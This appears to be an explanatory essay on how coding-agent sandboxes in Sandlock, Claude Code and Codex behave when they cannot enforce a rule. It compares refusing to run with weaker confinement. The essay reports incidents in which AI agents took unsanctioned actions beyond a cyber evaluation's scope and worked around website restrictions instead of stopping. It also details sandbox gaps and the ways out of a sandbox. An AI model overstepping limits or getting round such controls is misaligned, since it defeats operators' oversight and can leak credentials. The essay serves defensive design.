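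Published cases overrepresent failures that harmed outsiders and occurred at organizations that looked for such failures. Anthropic began its search because of another company's disclosure, and its first search missed an incident. Companies that have not searched may have similar problems but nothing to publish. Anthropic also mentioned misconfigurations in its internal evaluations that harmed nobody outside the company, but it did not say how many there were.

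This selection may also hide expressiveness gaps. None of the sandboxes that operators wrongly believed closed was open because the policy language could not state the operator's basic rule, and that limitation did not cause the overly broad cloud grants at Capital One, Microsoft and AWS either. But when a sandbox cannot express a rule and this limit is documented, the software is working as designed, so an operator who loses data as a result may have no flaw to report.

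Incident reports and security advisories rarely cover sandboxes that block harmless work, because the user can change the settings or turn the sandbox off. Suppose two sandboxes are each given 10,000 harmless tasks. One leaves the network open in 2 of them, and the other never leaves it open but refuses to start 1,500. A collection of incident reports would include at most the 2 open runs and none of the 1,500 refusals.

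## Refusing to run

When a sandbox cannot enforce one of the operator's rules, the most cautious response is to fail closed. The sandbox can refuse to start the agent or to run a single command, and the organization running the agent can suspend a whole activity until its controls improve. Sandlock and Codex refuse by default in several such cases. Claude Code usually refuses only if someone changes its settings.

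### Fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the standard argument for failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight principles for secure design, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that nobody has access until a rule grants it. A design mistake in such a system usually stops somebody from doing their work, and people soon notice. If the system instead lists what is forbidden, a mistake tends to leave something open, and normal use may never reveal it.

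Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about individual access decisions, but their reasoning also applies to starting a sandbox. On a developer's computer, a program normally starts with all of the user's access, and the sandbox takes most of it away. Even if the sandbox's rules grant permissions one by one, the agent keeps all of the user's access when the sandbox fails to start. A launcher can remove this risk by refusing to start the agent without a working sandbox.

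Refusing to run matters most when the operator relies on the missing restriction. Claude Code has a mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, so the sandbox takes the place of a person reading each command. Operators also assume the restrictions hold when they decide which credentials to give the agent.

Refusing to run forces the operator to find out that a restriction is missing, although a warning would do the same if somebody read it before the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the missing restriction gives each run a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing damage. If the agent holds a production key that could do $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $1,000, so a $200 task is not worth running. Without the key, the possible damage might be $20,000 and the expected loss $20, so the task would be worth running. An operator who does not know about the missing restriction has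 no reason to remove the key.

### Refusing to start

Sandlock checks the kernel's Landlock interface at startup and refuses to run if it is older than version 6, which arrived with Linux 6.12. Wang and Zheng chose this over silently falling back to a weaker policy. The minimum is built in, so users do not have to enable it. Developers who use Landlock's Rust library can request similar strictness through its HardRequirement level.

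This minimum applies whatever the policy contains. Linux 6.8, for example, has version 4 of the interface, which can enforce the workspace rule and restrict TCP ports but lacks the control over signals and abstract Unix sockets that version 6 added. An operator whose specification needs neither still could not use Sandlock on that machine. A single version number is hard to get wrong, however. Checking each policy against the kernel's features would cause fewer refusals, but the tool would need a correct list of the features each policy requires, and an omission could leave a restriction unenforced.

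Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if a user turns it on but it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. The `failIfUnavailable` option, which Anthropic suggests for organizations that require sandboxing, makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. The setting applies when the platform is unsupported or a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, but it does not check whether the sandbox can enforce each of the operator's rules. On Linux, for instance, the filter that blocks Unix sockets is optional, so the sandbox can start without it and leave those sockets open.

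Without any setting, Codex rejects policies that its older Landlock-based method cannot represent safely, and it stops if ripgrep fails while searching for secret files. On native Windows, it can usually enforce the secrets rule, so it doesn't need to refuse.

OpenAI has also dropped support for WSL1, the older version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex supported WSL1 through release 0.114. Release 0.115 ended that support by moving Codex's Linux sandbox to bubblewrap. The new default sandbox can express more policies, but WSL1 users no longer have a supported sandbox. They can move to WSL2, which works with both Codex and Claude Code.

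#### Machines on which the tool never starts

A user may be unable to fix the cause of a refusal. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs, and someone with administrator rights has to add an exception. Containers can block the same operation. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so a company that set `failIfUnavailable` for everyone would stop the tool from running there until those users moved to WSL2.

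If a container blocks Codex's sandbox, OpenAI recommends configuring the container to provide the isolation, then running Codex inside with full access. The agent then cannot reach the rest of the machine, but it can read everything in the container, including any secret files in the repository. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out everything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and advises using this setup only with trusted repositories. An operator can still enforce the secrets rule by leaving the .env files out of the container.

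OpenAI's example container also includes bubblewrap and a firewall with a list of permitted hosts. If the container has the necessary privileges, Codex can run its normal sandbox inside it, so the operator can use both boundaries.

### Refusing one command

A sandbox can also start normally and refuse only the actions it cannot check. Sandlock does this when it cannot freeze the processes that might change a new program's arguments. The agent can continue with other work, so refusing one command is usually less disruptive than refusing to start.

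Codex also blocks actions when it cannot complete a check. When its network proxy is on, it blocks a connection if the hostname lookup fails or times out. Users can also have a second AI agent, instead of a person, review requests to leave the sandbox. If that review fails, times out or returns an answer Codex cannot parse, Codex does not perform the action. Both the proxy and the automatic reviewer are off by default, but once a user enables them, they fail closed without further settings.

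In Claude Code, a block is not final by default. The model may analyze the failure and ask to run the same command again outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, who approves the retry depends on the permission mode:

- In Manual mode and the mode that accepts file edits, the user gets a prompt.
- In auto mode, a separate model evaluates the command.
- In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the retry runs without a prompt.
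- In the "dontAsk" mode, Claude Code denies the retry.

A rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Suppose an operator allows every use of curl, a program for sending web requests, because the sandbox limits the hosts it can contact. The same rule lets curl run again outside the sandbox, without those limits. The operator can require a prompt for every such retry, or turn retries off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

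A strict configuration for Claude Code therefore needs three settings:

```
{ "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
} }
```

These settings still cover only shell commands, and a command on the list of exemptions runs outside the sandbox anyway.

| Tool | Situation | Refusal | Default or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock interface older than version 6 | Does not start | Default |
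| Sandlock | Cannot check an operation soundly | Denies the operation | Default |
| Claude Code | Sandbox cannot start | Exits at startup | Optional: `failIfUnavailable` |
| Claude Code | Command fails inside the sandbox | Does not retry it outside | Optional: `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false |
| Codex | Landlock-based method cannot represent the policy | Rejects the configuration | Default |
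| Codex | ripgrep fails while searching for secret files | Stops setting up the sandbox | Default |
| Codex | Automatic reviewer fails or times out | Does not perform the action | Default once the reviewer is on |

#### Lost work and persistent agents

Retries outside the sandbox exist because some tools do not work inside it. Without retries, a harmless build or test may fail, and the agent may be unable to finish the task. A refusal partway through can also leave work half done. If a script renames a function in 20 files and the sandbox stops it after 10, the project may no longer compile. A launcher should therefore check whatever it can before the agent starts, when there is no unfinished work to lose.

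Blocked agents also do not always give up. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. The institute thinks this contributed to their unsanctioned actions but does not fully explain them, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Refusing a command therefore contains an agent only if the sandbox also covers the other ways to get the same result. Explaining the rule clearly also helps, as the ActPlane experiments showed.

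After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic chose a stronger response for its own evaluations. A classifier checks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task loses more work when the classifier is wrong, but it prevents further attempts in that run.

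### Users who switch the sandbox off

A refusal protects nobody if the user responds by turning the sandbox off. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, holds that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. An agent sandbox that often stops legitimate work violates this principle, however carefully its designers chose the defaults.

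Users can also exempt individual commands. In Claude Code, commands that match the `excludedCommands` setting run with no file restrictions and no network proxy. A broad exemption can undo much of the sandbox. For example, if an exempted command runs scripts from a directory the agent can write to, the agent can write a script there and have it run with the user's full access. Where possible, Anthropic recommends keeping the command in the sandbox and making a narrower change, such as adding one writable directory or one permitted host.

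Claude Code limits accidental exemptions by requiring every command in a combined line to match an exemption. If an operator has exempted only Docker commands, a line that installs packages and then calls Docker stays in the sandbox.

An organization can take some of these choices away from its developers. If an administrator turns off unsandboxed retries in the managed settings, Claude Code also ignores exemptions and other settings in a repository's files that would loosen the sandbox, so a downloaded project can't weaken it through its own settings. But the administrator can't prevent a frustrated developer from using a different agent.

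None of the documentation or research discussed here measures how often developers disable an agent sandbox after it blocks them. That rate could reverse the case for refusing to run. Suppose 20 of a company's machines cannot enforce one network rule. If the tool runs anyway, 20 agents lack that one restriction. If it refuses and 5 of the 20 developers turn the whole sandbox off, 15 agents are no longer exposed, but 5 have no restrictions. Refusing is still better if the missing rule protects something important, but it may be worse if the rule is minor and the rest of the sandbox is valuable.

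An operator can reduce this effect by making the refusal easy to resolve. A message that names the missing package and gives the command to install it leaves less reason to disable the sandbox than a bare "permission denied". When only one rule is unenforceable, replacing it with a narrower rule that the sandbox can enforce may also let the work continue without exposing anything.

### Suspending a whole activity

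Organizations have also stopped entire evaluation programs when they found their controls inadequate. A person or committee makes this decision, usually after an incident, and can consider changes that a sandbox does not detect. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox worked as configured during the institute's July incident. No agent escaped it, and the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

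AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, but says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also relied on general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of the affected evaluation's 122 runs, which covered seven models.

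AISI then kept its highest-risk cyber evaluations paused while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and reassessed the design of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most evaluation activity that week, about nine weeks after the incident. It described the completed work as a first phase.

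A pause like this can leave dangerous capabilities undiscovered, and AISI exists to find them before the public gets access to a model. Pausing only the highest-risk evaluations limited that risk. AISI still allows internet access in future cyber evaluations, since some need it to resemble a real attack, but staff now have to justify it in each case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

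Anthropic also resumed cyber evaluations in stages after its July incidents, which involved a test environment that was open by mistake. It had paused outside companies' evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It said it did so because it had relied largely on a single layer of defense and because OpenAI's incident had shown that a model could escape even a sealed sandbox. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation were running again with new safeguards. For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic now works with its partners to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope.

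Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others an improved classifier. Reopening the environments one at a time allowed some training to resume before every problem was solved.

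In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four types of these actions, including submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered these cases significantly less severe than the July incidents and found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reports the suspension.

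Anthropic needed a rule like "use websites only in ways their owners would accept". No network policy can express this, because the same web form may be harmless on one site and sensitive on another. Any firewall can enforce "no live internet" instead, but this stricter rule also prevents evaluations of how well a model handles live websites, including how reliably it respects their restrictions.

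## Running with weaker confinement

The alternative to refusing to run the agent is degraded confinement, in which the sandbox enforces the rules it can and the agent runs without the rest. Landlock's developers recommend this for most programs. The case for it is weaker for agents, because operators often give an agent more freedom on the assumption that the whole sandbox is working.

### The case for best effort

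A developer who adds Landlock to a program rarely knows which kernels its users will have. Salaün therefore recommends a "best-effort" approach: the program checks which Landlock version the kernel supports, drops the restrictions that version lacks, and enforces the rest. Requiring every restriction would exclude users of older kernels, while using only the oldest restrictions would give users of newer kernels less protection than they could have.

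Salaün's sample code drops the TCP restrictions but keeps the file restrictions if the Landlock interface is older than version 4. If the kernel has no Landlock, the code prints a message and carries on without a sandbox. Salaün takes the same view of errata, which are faults in Landlock that later kernels fix. A program can check whether the kernel has a particular fix, but Salaün advises nearly all developers not to, because a program that disables its sandbox when a fix is missing may be less secure than one that keeps the imperfect sandbox.

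Running with weaker confinement makes sense for a document viewer that sandboxes itself in case it has a bug. The user will open the document either way, so every restriction the kernel can enforce is a gain. But some missing features matter more than they seem to. Before version 8, for example, Landlock cannot restrict all threads of a running program at once. It restricts only the thread that makes the request and anything that thread starts later.

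### Three levels in the Rust library

Landlock's Rust library lets developers choose what happens when the kernel lacks a feature. Docs.rs' *landlock 0.4.5* defines three levels:

- BestEffort, the default, skips the missing feature and keeps the rest of the ruleset.
- SoftRequirement discards the whole ruleset and raises no error.
- HardRequirement returns an error.

After each request, the library updates a running result to "full" if the kernel supports everything requested so far, "no" if it supports nothing, and "partial" otherwise. A ruleset that lacks 1 of 20 restrictions therefore gets the same result as one that lacks 19.

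SoftRequirement is for programs that a sandbox might break. The documentation's example is a program that has to move files between directories, which version 1 of Landlock always blocks. The developer would rather run the program without a sandbox than have it fail to do its job. Making the same choice for an agent would put finishing the task ahead of containing the damage.

According to the documentation, HardRequirement is for "rare circumstances", such as security software that launches an untrusted component. The documentation's example requires the file restrictions from version 1 and makes newer ones optional.

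An agent's commands fit that description. The launcher starts code that nobody has reviewed, and a hostile web page may have influenced the agent's choice of command. Most of these commands may be ordinary builds and tests that developers run without a sandbox every day, but developers choose the commands they run, usually one at a time. The strict level therefore seems right for any restriction the operator relies on.

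#### A kernel that supports only the file rules

Suppose a launcher enforces the workspace rule and also limits TCP connections to port 443. The machine runs Linux 6.6, which has version 3 of the Landlock interface and cannot restrict TCP. The file request succeeds, so the result is "full" at first. The TCP request then has a different effect at each level:

| Level | Writes outside the workspace | TCP connections | Outcome |
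|---|---|---|---|
| BestEffort | Blocked | Open on every port | PartiallyEnforced |
| SoftRequirement | Allowed | Open on every port | NotEnforced |
| HardRequirement | Depends on the launcher | Depends on the launcher | Error |

HardRequirement does not stop the agent by itself. If the launcher logs the error and starts the agent anyway, the agent runs with no Landlock restrictions, a worse outcome than under BestEffort.

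A launcher can also mix the levels by requesting the file and TCP restrictions under HardRequirement, then switching to BestEffort to request control over signals. On Linux 6.6 it would get an error. On Linux 6.8, which Sandlock rejects outright, it would start with files and TCP restricted and signals unrestricted. A level applies only to the requests that follow it, so if the launcher selects HardRequirement after declaring the TCP restriction, the library will already have skipped that restriction on Linux 6.6.

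Under BestEffort, the agent in this example cannot damage files outside its workspace, but it can send anything it can read to any machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network isolation depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Enforcing half of a sandbox's rules may therefore prevent much less than half of the harm.

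### How Claude Code and Codex degrade

#### Claude Code without its sandbox

If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, shell commands can run without any of its file or network limits. Anthropic's May 2026 documentation described a warning when this happens. The October version describes the same fallback but no longer mentions a warning, so users cannot count on one. They can open the `/sandbox` panel, which lists missing packages, or set `failIfUnavailable`.

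Some protection remains because Claude Code's auto-allow mode approves only commands that run inside the sandbox. Other commands go through the regular permission process, where the user's saved rules and permission mode determine whether a prompt appears. A user who has allowed most commands may notice no difference.

#### The weaker mode inside containers

Bubblewrap normally gives each sandbox a fresh /proc, the directory through which Linux exposes information about running processes. An unprivileged container does not allow this, so sandboxed commands fail there. The setting `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` makes Claude Code reuse the container's existing /proc. Commands then work, but they can read information about processes that a fresh /proc would hide.

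Anthropic says this mode "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only when the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs. Unlike the default fallback, it takes effect only if someone turns it on, and the documentation explains what it exposes.

#### Codex's missing mounts

On 14 January 2026, a developer added read-only mounts to Codex's Linux sandbox because, according to the commit history (OpenAI, 2026), Landlock alone could not express a policy that protected a repository's .git directory but left the rest of the repository writable. That directory holds the project's history and can contain scripts that Git runs automatically.

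The mounts required user namespaces, and the whole sandbox failed to start on machines that did not allow them. That night, OpenAI's commit *fallback to Landlock-only when user namespaces unavailable* made Codex skip the mounts on those machines and continue as if they had succeeded. The agent still could not write outside the permitted directories, but it could change .git. The commit added no warning for the user, although the same code stopped with an explanatory message if a path it was supposed to protect did not exist.

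The fallback stayed in the code for about 11 hours. On the morning of 15 January, developers removed the mounts for everyone, which left .git without this protection on all Linux machines. They updated the sandbox's documentation to match.

Codex no longer behaves this way. OpenAI (2026) made bubblewrap the default sandbox on 11 March and says it mounts .git read-only. On 6 April, OpenAI (2026) added a check that bubblewrap can create the namespaces it needs.

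If the check fails, Codex shows a warning at startup. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends a security profile that permits namespaces only for bubblewrap. If that does not work, users can lift Ubuntu's restriction on namespaces for the whole machine, which gets the agent's sandbox running but removes a protection from every other program.

### Asking a person

A sandbox can also prompt the user for permission before dropping a restriction. In some permission modes, Claude Code does this before it retries a command outside the sandbox. The prompt is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", so the user can tell it apart from an ordinary one.

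A retry removes more than the restriction that caused the failure. If a test fails because it needs one more writable directory, the retry also gives it unrestricted network access. A narrower exception is better where one exists. In auto mode, for example, the model can list the extra hosts a command needs, and a classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs.

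#### Evidence on approval fatigue

Several studies suggest that people often approve such requests without reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands.

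Anthropic's controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

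The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and developers might take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the setting was just as artificial at the start.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, so awareness of the risk does not seem to be enough to ensure close review. The sample was not representative, and the survey cannot show what caused the difference.

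The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever the script contains.

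Some tools let users turn one approval into a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than preference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts. It also says that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

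#### More prompts when the sandbox is missing

A working sandbox reduces the number of decisions a person has to make. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode.

If the sandbox were missing and every action needed approval, the user would face 10,000 prompts instead of 720. Some actions would be harmless enough to run without a prompt, but the user would still face more prompts, and each decision would matter more. Asking a person therefore works best for rare exceptions and poorly as a replacement for the whole sandbox.

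A second model can take over much of the reviewing. In the same illustration, OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those, so only 3 reached the user. On synthetic tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

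A reviewer can reasonably substitute for an inattentive person, but not for a missing network rule, because it judges a command before it runs, whereas a kernel or proxy can still block a connection that nobody predicted.

### Reducing what the agent can damage

#### Removing credentials

An operator can compensate for a missing restriction by removing what the restriction would have protected. For example, if a sandbox cannot limit which hosts the agent contacts, the operator can withhold production keys so that the agent cannot leak them. The agent could still leak source code.

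The operator has to remove the key in a way that does not depend on the sandbox, for example by keeping it off the machine entirely. Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting can hide files and environment variables, but it applies only to sandboxed commands, so it does nothing if the sandbox fails to start. If the user turns off only the file restrictions, the setting no longer blocks the listed credential files, but it still removes the environment variables. Another setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from the environment of every process Claude Code starts, with or without a sandbox.

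Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The agent gets a credential with limited scope. A proxy checks each Git operation, including whether a push targets the permitted branch, before adding the real token.

#### Cutting the network

A sandbox that cannot enforce a detailed network rule can often block network access entirely. On the Linux 6.6 machine, Landlock cannot allow connections only to port 443, but a seccomp filter can block new internet sockets. As long as the launcher also closes existing connections, this block allows no network access that the original policy forbids. However, it also prevents the agent's commands from fetching documentation or installing packages.

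Completing network tasks before the agent starts reduces that loss. According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex has a setup phase that can install dependencies over the network before the agent phase begins. The example operator could likewise download the documentation and packages in advance. This would not help an agent whose task is to search the web.

Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime, which can confine the whole Claude Code process, has a similarly cautious fallback. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, if the runtime finds no settings file in the default location, it still starts, but it blocks the network and allows writes only to a few built-in paths. Claude Code then cannot reach its model, so the user soon notices. If the settings file exists but is invalid, the runtime does not start.

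#### Moving to a virtual machine

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an operator whose server has an old kernel can run the agent on a newer one without upgrading the server. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it compares, but rates the setup effort as high. Its cloud sessions provide a dedicated virtual machine on Anthropic's computers without that effort.

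Like a container, a virtual machine protects the host but does not enforce the whole specification. The operator still has to leave the .env files out of it and restrict its network connection.

### Permissions that outlast the restrictions

The case for best effort compares a partial sandbox with no sandbox and assumes that everything else stays the same. That assumption holds for the document viewer. But an operator who expects full confinement may give an agent credentials, approve its commands automatically and let it run overnight. If part of the sandbox then fails to start, the agent keeps those permissions without the restrictions that justified them. It may be more dangerous than an agent with no sandbox, because an operator who knew there was no sandbox would have withheld the credentials.

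Codex's January fallback worked this way. The commit changed the sandbox code and its tests but not the approval rules, so Codex still treated commands as sandboxed after .git had become writable, and neither the mount nor an extra approval prompt protected it.

Claude Code lets a user turn off file isolation and keep the network limits, but it still approves sandboxed commands automatically unless the user disables that separately. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit startup files or Claude Code's own settings and gain more access on the next run. Allow rules cause a similar problem because a rule written for a sandboxed command also approves retrying that command outside the sandbox.

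In other cases, Claude Code withdraws permissions that have become too risky. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules return when the user switches to another mode. A launcher could treat missing restrictions the same way by recording which restrictions each permission depends on:

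| Permission | Restrictions it depends on | If one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of commands | File and network limits | Ask a person or a reviewing model |
| Access to a production key | Network limits | Remove the key before starting |
| Unattended overnight run | File and network limits | Move the run to a virtual machine |

Replacing automatic approval with human review may help the least. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, reviewers would stop about 14 of 100 dangerous commands, or about 5 late in a session. If the launcher removed the production key instead, none of those commands could use it.

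The launcher can do this only if it knows that a restriction is missing. Landlock's PartiallyEnforced status does not identify the missing restriction, and no status would have revealed a fault like the empty host list that left Anthropic's sandbox library open. An agent's launcher should still check the status before it hands out keys and permissions, even though Docs.rs advises sandboxed programs to use it only for logging or informing users. That advice suits a program like a document viewer, which does the same work whatever the kernel supports.
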